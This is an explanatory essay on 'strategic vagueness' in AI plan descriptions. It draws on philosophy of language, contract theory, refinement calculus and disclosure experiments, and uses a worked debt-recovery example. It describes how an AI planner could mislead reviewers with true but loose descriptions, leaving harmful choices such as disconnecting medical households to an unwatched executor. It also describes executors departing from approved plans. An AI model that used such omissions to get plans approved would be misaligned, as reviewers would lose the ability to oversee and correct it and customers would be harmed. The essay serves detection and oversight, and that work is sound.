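# Strategic vagueness in AI plans: true descriptions that leave harmful choices to execution

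## What is a plan description, and when is its vagueness strategic?

Strategic vagueness in AI planning means leaving a consequential choice out of a proposed plan because stating it would make approval less likely. An AI system describes what it intends to do, someone approves the description, and the missing choice is made during the work. Every sentence of the description can be true, and any harm comes from what it permits.

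Most of the theory behind this subject began outside AI. Philosophers of language have studied how true statements mislead, and economists and lawyers have studied why sensible people sign contracts with gaps in them.

### Planning, review and execution

A plan description is a text in which an AI system, the planner, proposes a course of action. A reviewer, who may be a person or another AI model, reads the description before anything happens and approves or rejects it. If the reviewer approves it, an executor carries out the plan. The executor may be the planner, a different model or a member of staff.

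Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) noted in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that AI planning systems had typically constructed their plans before execution and separately from it, on the assumption that the world would not change in between. The world does change, but the gap is still useful because it gives a reviewer the chance to stop a bad plan before it does any harm.

Oversight tends to be heavier before execution than after it begins, mostly for practical reasons. A reviewer can read all of a description that may be only a page long, but execution may involve thousands of small actions, recorded in logs that nobody has time to read. A rejected description can be rewritten, whereas halting a half-finished job can leave customers, money or data in an awkward state.

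Approval also tends to settle later questions in advance. Bratman and colleagues deliberately build something similar into their design for a rational agent. The agent screens out options that conflict with its existing plans and tends not to reconsider those plans, so it need not rethink everything at every step. An organisation that approves a plan saves the same effort. Steps that fit the approved description do not go back to the reviewer, and the executor does any remaining deliberation.

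The reviewer may well be a language model, since people cannot read every proposal from a large number of agents. In one arrangement, the model predicts whether a well-informed human would approve the plan. But a person who knows all about electricity billing and debt law may still not know what the executor will do, because the description does not include it. A model that predicts this person's verdict won't account for the executor's choices either. To predict the verdict of someone who had watched the whole plan unfold, the model would also have to forecast the execution, which is much harder.

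### The overdue accounts

Suppose an electricity company asks an AI system to deal with unpaid bills. The system proposes to "contact customers with overdue accounts and take appropriate steps to recover what they owe". A manager finds nothing odd in the sentence and approves the plan.

A refinement of this description is a fully specified course of action that fits it. The description's latitude is the range of refinements that it permits, and here the range is wide:

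| Open choice | A mild refinement | A harsh refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Which accounts count | Undisputed bills, 90 days late | Any bill one day late, disputed or not |
| How to make contact | A letter, then a phone call | Daily calls, some to the customer's workplace |
| What to offer | Payment by instalments | Full payment at once |
| What follows silence | A second reminder | Sale of the debt to a collection agency |
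| Whether to cut off supply | Never | Automatically, after two reminders |
| Whom to exempt | Households that depend on medical equipment | Nobody |

Two settings for each of six choices already give 64 combinations, and most of the choices have more than two settings. The outcomes range from sending customers a polite reminder to cutting the power to a home where someone relies on a ventilator. An auditor who later compared the approved sentence with the record would struggle to find a false word in it, because the system did contact customers with overdue accounts and take steps to recover the money. The sentence alone shows how wide the range is, but calculating how bad a bet the manager made requires knowing which refinements the executor is likely to choose.

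The auditor's one foothold is the word "appropriate". Whether it holds any weight depends on what kind of looseness it has.

### Vagueness, ambiguity, generality and omission

In everyday speech, "vague" covers several faults that philosophers distinguish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* defines the strict sense: a term is vague if it has borderline cases. For example, a man 1.8 metres in height is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and no further measurement will settle whether he is tall.

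"Appropriate" is vague in this sense, and it is vaguer than "tall" because it has no single scale. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives "good" and "intelligent" as examples of such multidimensional terms, which leave open which qualities matter and how to weigh them. The manager may take "appropriate" to mean fair to the customer, while an executor scored on money recovered may take it to mean effective. Cutting off a ventilator might be an effective way to get a bill paid, but hardly anyone would think it fair.

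An expression is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings, as "bat" does. A speaker can clear up an ambiguity by saying which meaning was intended, but can't settle a borderline case that way without stretching the word's meaning. The closest thing to an ambiguity in the company's sentence is "what they owe", which might mean the overdue amount or the whole balance, including charges not yet due. Asking the company which it meant would resolve this.

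A general term, by contrast, has a single, clear meaning that many things satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a speaker with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who announces a visit to one of them. The meaning is clear, but the words don't specify which city. "Steps" is general in the same way, since a reminder letter and disconnection are both plainly steps towards recovering a debt.

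A description can also omit something entirely. Nothing in the company's sentence relates to medical equipment. A careful manager might read "steps" and ask which ones, but would think to ask about ventilators only if they already knew that some households rely on them and that utilities sometimes cut those households off.

Most of the danger in plan descriptions comes from generality and omission, so "strategic vagueness" is a slightly loose name. It follows ordinary usage, where "vague" can simply mean abnormally general, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness. Diplomats are similarly loose with "strategic ambiguity", the usual name for America's deliberately non-specific policy on Taiwan.

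An observation in the same entry explains why hidden generality is awkward for a reviewer. Learning that a word has a second meaning doesn't weaken a belief, so someone who holds that all bachelors are men can learn that "bachelor" is also a word for a male seal and remain just as sure. Hidden generality is different, because the newly discovered cases fall under the original claim. A girl in Africa who asserts that no elephant can be domesticated ought to become less sure when she learns that India has another species. The manager who approved "appropriate steps" with letters and phone calls in mind is in her position, but may not learn what else the phrase covers until after the power has been shut off.

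A planner can also be vague for innocent reasons. The more specific a claim is, the less likely it is to be true, and vague words let speakers stay truthful when they are uncertain. Strict instructions never to write anything false therefore give a planner a reason to leave out detail.

### How a true description misleads

The philosopher Paul Grice developed the standard account of how people convey more than they say. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he proposed that people in conversation expect one another to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires. He called this the "cooperative principle" and divided it into maxims. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. For example, someone who needs four screws while mending a car expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. The maxim of quality is not to assert what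 you believe is false or lack evidence for.

Because listeners expect cooperation, they draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. Grice called these conclusions implicatures. In one of his examples, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), a driver mentions being low on petrol and a second person replies that there is a station around the corner. The driver concludes that the station is open, since the remark would otherwise be useless. The second person never asserted this, and could have cancelled the implicature by adding that he did not know whether the station was open.

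The manager's implicit reasoning about the overdue accounts is much the same. The planner is writing for someone who must decide whether to approve the plan, and disconnection would obviously bear on that decision. A cooperative planner that was considering disconnection would have mentioned it. The description doesn't mention it, so the manager concludes that the plan doesn't involve it. Each step is reasonable, but the conclusion may be false, and the planner never stated it.

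Grice distinguished several ways a speaker can fail to fulfill a maxim. A speaker may violate one quietly, which is liable to mislead. A speaker may also opt out openly, for example by saying "my lips are sealed." And sometimes the maxims clash, because the speaker cannot be as informative as the listener would like without going beyond the evidence.

A planner can face a real clash of this sort. It does not know on Monday which customers will ignore a reminder on Friday, so it cannot truthfully list the accounts that will need firmer treatment. But it can add, "Later steps, which may include disconnection, depend on the replies." That sentence cancels the implicature without committing the planner to anything about a particular household. So although uncertainty can excuse a planner for not deciding yet, it is a much weaker excuse for not mentioning the decision.

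Paltering is using a true statement to mislead someone on purpose. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Paltering*, say that a lie involves an intent to deceive, literally false words and a listener who ends up with a false belief. Paltering involves the same intent and false belief, but without the false words. For example, one of the two researchers makes furniture, and his friends know it. If a friend admires the shop-bought desk in his office and he replies "thank you", he has paltered. Schauer and Zeckhauser conjecture that palters do more harm in total than lies, because a palter is harder to identify and easier to disown, since the palterer can always plead a misunderstanding and point to the exact words.

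In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) distinguish paltering, which is active, from lying by omission, which is passive. In their example, a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate tells her, while negotiating her offer, that more than 100 people applied and that the ten strongest got interviews. Both statements are true, but together they falsely suggest that there are other suitable candidates. A strategically vague plan description usually mixes the two kinds of deception. Not mentioning the medical households is an omission, while the word "appropriate" is closer to a palter because it actively reassures.

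Omissions can go undiscovered. Rogers and colleagues cite a negotiation experiment by Schweitzer and Croson over a computer with a faulty hard drive, in which buyers who asked no direct question never learned of the fault. In Rogers and colleagues' own experiments with human negotiators, people who paltered, or misled others with true statements, focused on the truth of what they said and judged themselves fairly kindly. Their targets focused on the false impression and, once they found out, judged paltering about as harshly as lying. Researchers have since measured paltering in language models.

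Schauer and Zeckhauser doubt that vague language by itself usually counts as paltering, because nearly every buyer knows how to discount a used-car dealer's "cream puff". An experienced manager may likewise discount "appropriate steps" as standard filler at the end of a proposal. In that case the description misleads nobody, but the manager still approves the plan and the executor still has the latitude, so a loose description can harm a reviewer who believes nothing false about it.

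### Why good plans leave things out

A reviewer could avoid all this by rejecting every unfinished plan, if competent planners did not leave so much unfinished for good reasons.

Bratman (1987) developed a theory of intention in which intentions are elements of partial plans, and Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned it into a design for machines. An agent has limited time to compute and limited knowledge of what is coming, so detailed plans for the far future are often wasted effort. It makes sense to settle the goal first and leave the means for later. For example, someone might decide to buy a book on the way home but put off choosing the route and the credit card. As the time approaches, the agent must fill in whatever the plan needs to succeed.

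*Open-ended planning* (Ortiz, 2000) describes a similar case in which a robot has to fetch a pen. The robot learns that the pens are in a cabinet in the printer room, across from the conference room, but it does not know which room is the printer room. It does better to head for the conference room and look around than to plan for every possible office and cabinet, which would be absurd. Ortiz's framework lets a designer specify which facts the planner may put off finding out, and which it may assume for now and check later.

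He also has the robot consider, before it leaves, whether the cabinet needs a key. Some facts are easy to establish at the start, and a robot that acts on a wrong assumption about them may have to retrace its steps or may be unable to reach the goal. In the utility's plan, the planner finds out who will answer a reminder by sending reminders, as the robot finds the printer room by setting out. Identifying the medical households is more like checking whether the cabinet needs a key. If the company already keeps a register of them, the planner can consult it in advance, and partial planning is no reason to put that off, since a wrong disconnection may be impossible to undo.

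Contract theory offers a different defence of gaps. Incomplete contracts are traditionally explained by the cost of drafting and by people's inability to think of everything. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argued that gaps are often essential to a well-designed contract, because when some of the performance cannot be verified, it is often best to leave other, verifiable parts unspecified. Sanga (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, explains that if one party's performance is partly unverifiable, it may be best to give the other party discretion over its own. For example, a client who could never prove in court that a builder had been careless might leave the size of the final bonus open. Rasmusen describes such a gap as a threat that an otherwise vulnerable party can use.

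It matters who holds the discretion. Sanga's intuition is that it goes to the party who depends on the other's unverifiable performance. The client may see that the builder was careless but lack proof that a court would accept, and the open bonus makes up for that. A loose plan description gives discretion to the executor, whose own conduct is in question, and the argument doesn't support that. If anything, it suggests that the reviewer should keep some discretion, which would help only if the reviewer could see what the executor had done.

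Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, use the report's central term in a favourable sense. They study the clause that lets a buyer walk away from an acquisition if the target company suffers a "material adverse change" before closing. Commentators had urged parties to replace the phrase with numbers, such as a set fall in revenue. Numbers are easy to verify but are an unreliable sign of a company's health, since revenue can dip in a sound business and hold up for a while in a failing one.

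The vague phrase sends the dispute to court, which is expensive. Choi and Triantis argue that this expense can be useful because it reveals what the seller privately knows. A seller who knows the business is sound expects to win, so it has more reason to pay for a lawsuit against a buyer who walks away than a seller who knows the business has deteriorated. This works only if the court's judgment is at least roughly accurate and the legal costs fall within a certain range relative to the stakes. Choi and Triantis do not compare vague clauses with the other remedies for the same problem.

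So a vague term can be justified when someone independent will rule on it later. "Appropriate steps" would be easier to defend if customers could challenge a disconnection before someone other than the executor, and before it took effect. When the executor alone interprets the phrase, there is no independent check like the court in the acquisition.

Rasmusen also describes a less innocent reason for incomplete contracts than the others. A party may avoid proposing a clause for fear that the other side will deduce that he has private information. A planner can be in the same position. Even a safeguard, such as a promise to check the medical register before disconnecting anyone, reveals to the manager that the plan could involve disconnecting people.

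### A test for strategic vagueness

A missing choice counts as strategic vagueness when four conditions hold:

1. The choice was foreseeable when the planner wrote the description.
2. It matters, in that a reviewer might approve one way of making it and reject another.
3. Someone will make it under weaker oversight than the description received.
4. The planner would have stated it had it been harmless.

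The exemption for medical households can meet all four conditions. Anyone planning debt recovery for an electricity company can foresee that some customers who don't pay will depend on powered equipment. The manager would care about this. The third condition also holds if the executor works through the accounts overnight with no one watching.

Many other gaps fail at least one of the conditions. A storm that closes the call centre halfway through the campaign could not be foreseen in useful detail. The hour at which letters go out does not matter. The gap about disconnection would fail the third condition if the executor had to get a manager's signature for each disconnection, with the household's details attached.

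The fourth condition is the hardest to establish, because it concerns a description that the planner did not write. The best evidence comes from comparing how the planner describes different versions of the task, such as one where the final step for non-payers is disconnection and one where it is a free visit from a debt adviser. If the planner regularly mentions the visit but regularly writes "appropriate steps" instead of disconnection, brevity does not explain the difference. Uneven detail within one description is weaker evidence, as when a plan specifies the wording of the reminder and the colour of the envelope but is vague about the step that could hurt customers.

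A gap that meets the first three conditions but not the fourth is still dangerous. Even if the planner is equally terse about everything, the household loses its power, and the reviewer has the same reason to ask for the missing choice. When the fourth condition is also met, a reviewer can expect gaps to keep appearing where the harm is, and so cannot treat them as random.

### Intended and selected vagueness

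Schauer and Zeckhauser use "paltering" only for calculated deception. This restriction is hard to apply to an AI planner, which may have no intentions or may have intentions that are impossible to establish, so "strategic vagueness" covers two cases.

A planner might leave disconnection out of a proposal because it works out that mentioning it would get the proposal rejected. The same omission can arise without any such calculation. If reviewers gave lower ratings during training to descriptions that mentioned disconnection, the model could gradually learn to write "appropriate steps" instead of listing the steps. This is an example of approval pressure, which is training or selection that favours descriptions the reviewer rates highly. Outcome pressure favours descriptions whose execution later earns high reward. It could also make descriptions vaguer, since a loose description leaves the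 executor free to do whatever scores best. Whether either pressure has this effect in practice is an empirical question.

For a planner with a trained habit, the fourth condition of the test concerns its history, not its reasons. The planner would state the choice if doing so had not reduced approval during training. The comparison with the debt adviser applies to both cases because it depends only on what the planner writes.

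Schauer and Zeckhauser point out that traditional fraud requires an intent to mislead, while parts of securities and consumer protection law impose liability for false statements whether or not anyone meant to deceive. A reviewer deciding on a plan can similarly reasonably start from the effect of its description.

Whether a planner is vague on purpose matters for what the reviewer should try next. A planner that only has a habit of loose phrasing has no reason to dodge a direct question and may answer "does this include disconnection?" with a plain yes, while one that left disconnection out on purpose has reason to give another true but unhelpful answer. The question is worth asking in either case, but an evasive answer does not prove intent, because training that rewarded loose descriptions may also have rewarded loose answers.

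## How can a true description be approved and still lead to harm?

A manager who approves a loose description accepts every specific plan that fits it, but only one will be carried out. Whether the approval was a mistake depends on which one, and the manager has to decide before anybody knows. One way to study this decision is to treat a description as the set of specific plans it permits. A fully specified plan is a set with one member, while "Take appropriate steps" is a set with a great many, and the manager has to give a single verdict on all of them.

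### Three ways to score a description

Suppose the electricity company's sentence about overdue accounts permits only ten refinements:

| Refinements | Harm | Share of the debt recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Eight mild mixtures of letters, calls and instalments | 0 each | 40% each |
| One with daily calls to customers' workplaces | 20 | 55% |
| One with automatic disconnection after two reminders | 100 | 70% |

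The harm figures are points on the company's own scale, and disconnection scores 100 because some households depend on medical equipment. Company policy is to reject any plan that scores above 15.

A manager who scores the plan by the average harm of its refinements gets 12 (120 divided by ten) and approves it. A more suspicious manager scores it by its worst refinement, gets 100 and rejects it. A manager could also score the plan by the refinement the executor will choose. If the executor maximises recovery, it will disconnect people, so this score is also 100.

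If the planner had written out the disconnection plan in full, the set would have had one member and all three methods would have given 100. No manager who followed the policy could have approved it. The averaging manager approves the loose sentence, which allows the same conduct, because eight harmless refinements lower the average, even though the executor was never going to choose any of them.

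The averaging manager's forecast of 12 points of harm is correct on average for an executor that picks one of the ten refinements at random. The other 88 points arise because the executor searches for high recovery, and in this set the refinements that recover most also do most harm. If harsh treatment made customers stop paying altogether, so that disconnection recovered least, the same executor with the same latitude would choose a mild refinement and hurt nobody.

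Suppose the manager believes that the executor will probably choose at random but, with probability q, will maximise recovery. The expected harm is then 12 + 88q, which exceeds the limit of 15 once q is above about 3.4 per cent. To rely on the average, the manager would have to be nearly certain that the executor will ignore how much money comes in, and that is hard to justify for a system whose job is to recover debts.

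An executor can also be averse to harm and still exceed the company's limit. Suppose it will give up a fixed amount of recovery to avoid each point of harm. Moving from workplace calls to disconnection gains 15 percentage points of recovery and adds 80 points of harm, a gain of about 0.19 percentage points per point of harm. An executor that would give up less than that to avoid a point of harm still disconnects people. Moving from the mild refinements to workplace calls also gains 15 percentage points but adds only 20 points of harm, or 0.75 per point, so an executor with a rate between 0.19 and 0.75 phones people at work. Above 0.75, it uses letters and instalments.

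### One exclusion, and the trouble with excluding everything

The planner could have added two words to the description: "no disconnections". That removes one refinement out of ten, with a large effect on every score:

| Description | Average harm | Worst harm | Harm if the executor maximises recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate steps" | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, with no disconnections | 2.2 | 20 | 20 |
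| The same, with no disconnections or workplace calls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first exclusion prevents four fifths of the harm that a maximising executor would do. But the remaining harm of 20 is still over the limit, and the manager can't tell that from an average of 2.2. The exclusions also cost money, since the best available recovery falls from 70 per cent to 55 and then to 40.

Extra detail doesn't help the customers if it still lets the executor disconnect them. If the planner promised never to telephone before 9 a.m., and this ruled out one of the mild refinements, the average would rise to 13.3 and the executor would disconnect people as before.

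Scoring each plan by its worst refinement would have protected the households, but a manager who applied that rule strictly would approve hardly anything, because almost every ordinary plan has a terrible refinement. "Send each customer a reminder letter" permits a letter that threatens prison, or one that goes to an old address and tells a stranger about the debt. The planner can rule these out, but the longer description will have gaps of its own. The manager would therefore also reject the many plans that are incomplete for good reasons.

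People tolerate plans that leave choices open when they expect to be able to undo the result. *Waypoint* (2026), which reports interviews about planning with coding agents, found that five participants had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the implementation later or meant to inspect the finished work instead. This is reasonable for a piece of software, where the worst way of carrying out the plan may waste an afternoon, but not for a plan that could cut the power to a ventilator overnight.

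The remaining option is to predict the executor's choice. This gives the most useful score of the three when the prediction is right, but it requires the manager to know what the executor is trying to achieve, which the description may not include.

### Angels and demons

Computer scientists faced this problem long before anyone reviewed the plans of AI agents. A program specification also permits many implementations, and anyone reasoning about it has to assume something about who will choose among them. The two main assumptions are called angelic and demonic choice. *Synthesis of Strategies Using the Hoare Logic of Angelic and Demonic Nondeterminism* (Mamouras, 2016) describes the angel as the agent that represents our interests and fills in the details we left open so that we get the result we want. Demonic choice covers influences outside the program's control, such as a user who may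 type anything.

Back and von Wright's *Refinement Calculus* (1997) treats specifications and programs as contracts between agents. One contract requires an agent to add either 1 or 2 to a number x. If x starts at 0 and we want it to end at 1, we can be sure of success if we make the choice, but not if someone else does, because they may add 2. Our own choice is called angelic, and it secures a goal if at least one option does. Someone else's choice is called demonic, and it secures the goal only if every option does. If the manager wants to keep harm at or below 15, an angelic executor has eight ways to do so, and a demonic executor has two ways to prevent it.

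Back and von Wright say that the other agents may simply have different priorities, so "demonic" is not meant as an accusation. Because we cannot influence these agents' choices, we have to use worst-case scoring, which treats them as hostile, if we want to be certain of the outcome. A manager who would accept a small risk can make a less pessimistic assumption, provided there is some evidence for it.

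They also explain why a machine's choice can look free when it isn't. An agent's behaviour may follow strictly from internal information that outsiders cannot see, so it seems arbitrary to them. In the debt case, a manager who has read only the description would think any of the ten refinements might happen, while an engineer who knows that the executor's score depends on recovery alone would know that only one will.

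In planning research, by contrast, the angelic assumption is often correct. Wolfe's *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning* points out that earning a PhD can take millions of actions as small as typing a single letter. An agent cannot plan at that level, so it plans with larger actions, such as giving a conference talk, and needs to tell whether a plan works before considering the details. Wolfe's "angelic" semantics for these larger actions makes this possible.

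Vega-Brown and Roy (2018), in *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning*, apply the idea to a robot that must press switches to open the doors between it and its goal. They treat an abstract action, such as "stay in region 2 until you reach region 3", as the set of all paths that fit it, and they value the set by its best path. This is reasonable because the robot will pick the path itself and will look for the best one, but it would be far too optimistic if someone with other aims were picking.

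A planner that expects to execute its own plan can value "appropriate steps" in the same way. It values the sentence at a 70 per cent recovery because it will be free to choose the refinement that recovers most. For the manager, the same sentence carries a worst case of 100 points of harm. Back and von Wright describe a similar reversal between a client program and the server that handles its requests, in which each is the angel from its own side and the demon from the other's. Adding a refinement to the set can never reduce the planner's best recovery or the manager's worst-case harm. The two parties can therefore want opposite things from the same sentence without any ill will.

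Their contracts also let an agent attach an assumption. If the assumption is false, the agent has no further obligations and still counts as having satisfied the contract. A plan that begins "assuming the medical register is up to date" may work the same way. If the register is a year old, the promises that follow may no longer bind the executor. In the *Waypoint* interviews, one account of the main blind spot in reviewing plans was "whether the right context was set", and the study warns that a polished plan can hide uncertainty about its premises.

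### The refinement paradox

Disconnection is easy to recognise once it appears in a plan or a log. Research on computer security has found a case that is harder to detect, in which a specification looks safe and an implementation satisfies it, but the implementation is unsafe in a way that no single run reveals.

Morgan (2007), in *The Shadow Knows*, describes a program with a hidden value and a visible value of the same type, whose specification is to choose any visible value of that type. Suppose the hidden value is a four-digit PIN and the visible one is a number on a screen. The specification is then "display any four-digit number", which reveals nothing to an onlooker about the PIN. A programmer may implement it as "display the PIN". Because the PIN is a four-digit number, this is a correct refinement by the usual rules, but it reveals the PIN. Morgan (2009), in *How to brew-up a refinement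 ordering*, gives a simpler version of the paradox, in which refinement lets a programmer replace a secret that could have two values with one that can have only one, so it is no longer secret.

Someone who watched the screen once and saw 4071 would see no violation, because the specification allows 4071. The leak shows up only when runs are compared and a different PIN produces a different display. Computer scientists call a property of a set of runs, rather than of any single run, a hyperproperty. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) explains that refinement preserves safety properties, which rule out bad events within a run, but does not preserve hyperproperties. Its example is a data structure called a stack, which several parts of a program use at once. A published implementation correctly refines the simple version of the stack, yet whoever controls the order in which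 the parts run can use it to leak a secret that the simple version would protect.

The debt plan could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the description includes the sentence "telephone fifty overdue customers each day". One way to follow this is to call fifty whose surnames sound foreign. Each day's list would have fifty names, all of them overdue customers, so an auditor who checked any single call would find that it fits the plan. The auditor would have to compare the overdue customers who got calls with those who didn't to find the discrimination.

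Average harm has the same weakness as secrecy, because an assurance about a whole set of refinements may not hold for a smaller set taken from it. The ten refinements have an average harm of 12, but execution selects only one, which may be more harmful than that. A limit on the worst case still holds after execution, because no refinement selected from the ten can be worse than the worst of them.

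McIver and Morgan explain in *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* that if a specification requires a fair coin flip between two actions, every correct implementation has to flip a fair coin, but if it leaves the choice open, an implementation may always take the same action. The manager's average of 12 would be trustworthy if the description had required the executor to choose one of the ten refinements at random, with equal probability.

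They measure how much a program can leak by taking the maximum over every possible way of settling its open choices. A program that may display any value can reveal no more than the size of the secret or of the display, whichever is smaller. A four-digit display can reveal a whole four-digit PIN, about 13 bits of information, while an on/off lamp can reveal only one bit, whatever the programmer does. A reviewer can use the same approach with a plan. For example, a cap of ten workplace calls in total limits the damage from such calls, so the reviewer doesn't need to predict how the executor will use them.

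Not everyone accepts that there is a paradox here. McIver and Morgan quote the computer scientist Roscoe as saying that it would take "a high order of sophistry" to call a process secure when it is allowed to behave insecurely. On this view, neither the PIN specification nor "appropriate steps" was ever safe. McIver and Morgan add that ordinary refinement doesn't preserve speed, and nobody finds that paradoxical. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009), which describes several "devious" refinements that satisfy their specifications, also concedes that "paradox" may be an overstatement.

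The remedies differ in how much freedom they take away. Roscoe (1995), in *CSP and determinism in security modelling*, argued that the best confidentiality properties make the system deterministic from the viewpoint of a user without clearance. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) calls such a requirement conservative. It assumes that an attacker can pick any permitted implementation, and for a given input the system must look the same to an observer whatever the secret is and however the open choices are settled. The PIN program would have to display a number that the specification fixes in advance. The debt plan would have to set the order of the calls by a stated rule, such as oldest debt first, which would rule out the discriminatory refinement along with many harmless ones.

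McIver and Morgan report a less strict proposal by Lowe to distinguish the open choices that an untrustworthy insider can control from those the insider cannot. For the electricity company, this would mean worrying about the executor's choices and much less about those that depend on the weather or the post.

Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* solves this by changing what counts as a refinement. Alongside the secret, it tracks a "shadow", the set of values that an observer can't yet rule out. An implementation is acceptable only if it leaves the observer at least as ignorant as the specification did. "Display any four-digit number" leaves 10,000 possible PINs, but "display the PIN" leaves one, so it no longer counts as a refinement.

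Morgan's later paper draws the general lesson that a refinement inherits the good properties of its specification, but only properties of a kind that somebody chose beforehand. The designer therefore has to judge which observations are worth the effort of including, and Morgan remarks that too simple a choice could lead to deaths. The manager who approved "appropriate steps" ensured that customers with overdue accounts would hear from the company, but nobody had specified that no household should lose power.

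### Where the model breaks down

Real descriptions do not come with a table of all their possible refinements. Vega-Brown and Roy's robot has infinitely many possible paths, so they define each set of paths by constraints. They acknowledge that it can be difficult to find the best path in a set, or even to tell whether the set contains any path at all. They therefore use upper and lower bounds on cost, splitting a large set into smaller ones, tightening the bounds and discarding any part that cannot contain the best path. This method finds near-optimal plans in problems with 10^13 states.

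A reviewer could use the same method to look for harm instead of cost. The reviewer could divide refinements of the debt plan into those that include disconnection and those that don't. If the reviewer can show that no plan without disconnection does more than 20 points of harm, the review can focus on the plans with it. Vega-Brown and Roy require that every concrete plan in a set remain in at least one part when the set is split, which is the hard part for a reviewer. Someone could easily divide debt recovery into letters, calls and disconnections and forget that the company can also sell the debt. Sampling refinements can help, though it may miss rare ones.

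The average also depends on how the refinements are counted. If each of the eight mild refinements is split into a version that starts on Monday and one that starts on Tuesday, there are 18 refinements and the average harm drops from 12 to 6.7. If the manager instead splits only the disconnection plan by starting day, there are 11 refinements, the average rises to 20 and the plan fails. Neither split changes anything for the customers. An average needs probabilities, which a description doesn't provide when it leaves a choice open. The manager has to get them from knowledge of the executor, and might as well use that knowledge to predict its choice directly.

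Natural language causes a different problem because it does not settle which refinements belong to the set. If the manager reads "appropriate" as fair and the executor reads it as effective, the manager may count eight refinements, all harmless, while the executor may count ten. Both could score the plan without error and still disagree, because they are scoring different sets. A formal programming language avoids this by giving every statement a fixed meaning. But Morgan notes that even software developers almost never achieve stepwise refinement in full, partly because their requirements are vague and keep changing.

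Finally, the model assumes that the executor stays inside the set. According to *Waypoint*, an accepted plan does not bind its implementation. One participant had seen a coding agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out of the program. If an executor can depart from its plan like this, even a worst-case score is no guarantee. "No disconnections" protects the household with the ventilator only if something stops the executor from disconnecting it.

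## Why do reviewers not assume the worst about what is left unsaid?

An argument from economics implies that "appropriate steps" should have fooled nobody. If planners cannot lie, a sensible manager assumes the worst about anything they leave vague, so any planner whose plan is better than that has a reason to say so. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling. In experiments, unravelling tends to stop partway because many people don't assume the worst.

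### The unravelling argument

In this argument, a sender knows some fact and wants the receiver to think well of it, while the receiver only wants to be right. The sender may stay silent or be vague but may not say anything false.

Suppose a plan is scored on how gently it treats customers, from 0 (disconnect everybody) to 5 (letters only), with every score equally likely. The planner can state the score or say nothing, and the manager has to guess it. A manager who takes silence to mean an average plan guesses 2.5. Planners with a 3, 4 or 5 can beat that guess by stating their scores, so they do. Silence now comes only from planners with a 0, 1 or 2, and a manager who notices this lowers the guess to 1. The planner with a 2 then has a reason to state its score, which lowers the guess to 0.5, and the planner with a 1 does the same. In the end only the planner with a 0 stays silent, so the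 manager can infer the score from the silence.

Vague statements unravel too. If the manager reads "between 2 and 5" as 2, a planner with a 3 loses a point by using the phrase and would rather say "3". Only a planner with a 2 still has any use for it, so the manager's suspicious reading is correct. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2022) give the everyday example that someone who hears a student is "in the top ten" should conclude that the student came tenth.

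Worst-case scoring usually rejects nearly every plan. It doesn't here, because a planner that intends to send only letters writes "letters only" and gets approved. Reviewers are also right to suspect the planners that still write "appropriate steps", because those are the ones with something to hide.

The argument requires a planner that knows what the executor will do, can freely say so, and expects the manager to treat vagueness as a bad sign. The manager must also know these things about the planner and reason accordingly. Laboratory experiments usually ensure that the planner has this knowledge and can freely share it, then test whether people reason as the argument requires.

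### The "Spin Doctors" experiment

In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) ran the game with 158 people in Munich. Each person was either a sender or a receiver for all 15 rounds, with a new random partner each round. The computer gave the sender a number from 0 to 5, called the sender's type. The sender earned more when the receiver guessed higher, and the receiver earned more when the guess was closer to the type. After each round, both saw the type and the guess.

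Senders could not lie in either version. In the flexible version, they could send any range that contained the true type, while in the precise version they had to state the exact type or say nothing.

The researchers' model has two kinds of receiver. A naive receiver guesses the middle of whatever range the sender leaves open, much like a manager who scores a plan by its average refinement. A sceptical receiver guesses the bottom. The sender's best message in the flexible version then runs from the true type up to 5:

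| Sender's type | Best message | Naive guess | Sceptical guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Silence | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | "1 to 5" | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | "2 to 5" | 3.5 | 2 |
| 3 | "3 to 5" | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | "4 to 5" | 4.5 | 4 |
| 5 | "5" | 5 | 5 |

If a sender of type 2 announces "2 to 5", a sceptical receiver guesses 2, just as if the sender had announced "2". A naive receiver guesses 3.5. Vagueness therefore leaves sceptics' guesses unchanged and raises naive receivers' guesses by 1.5 points, so the sender benefits from it even if only one receiver in a hundred is naive.

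Most senders worked this out. The most common message from each type matched the table, except for type 1, whose senders were more likely to say nothing. In the precise version, senders of types 0 and 1 almost never disclosed, type 2 senders disclosed 40 per cent of the time, and senders of types 3 to 5 disclosed more than 80 per cent of the time.

Every receiver understood an exact number, but when senders in the flexible version were vague or silent, guesses clustered at the bottom of the range and at its exact middle, as the model predicts. On average, receivers guessed a quarter of the way up the range, while the true types lay only 13 per cent of the way up. When senders in the precise version were silent, receivers also guessed too high, about 1.65 against an average type of about 1.25. Deversi and colleagues classed 57 per cent of receivers as sceptical, meaning they made the naive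 guess in fewer than 15 per cent of the rounds where they had something to infer.

It is less clear whether precise language helped receivers overall. Their average error was 0.06 points smaller in the precise version, but with a standard error of 0.11, the difference was not statistically significant. Precise language did help naive receivers, whose errors were about a quarter of a point smaller, a significant difference. Sceptical receivers' errors were 0.14 points larger, but that difference was not significant.

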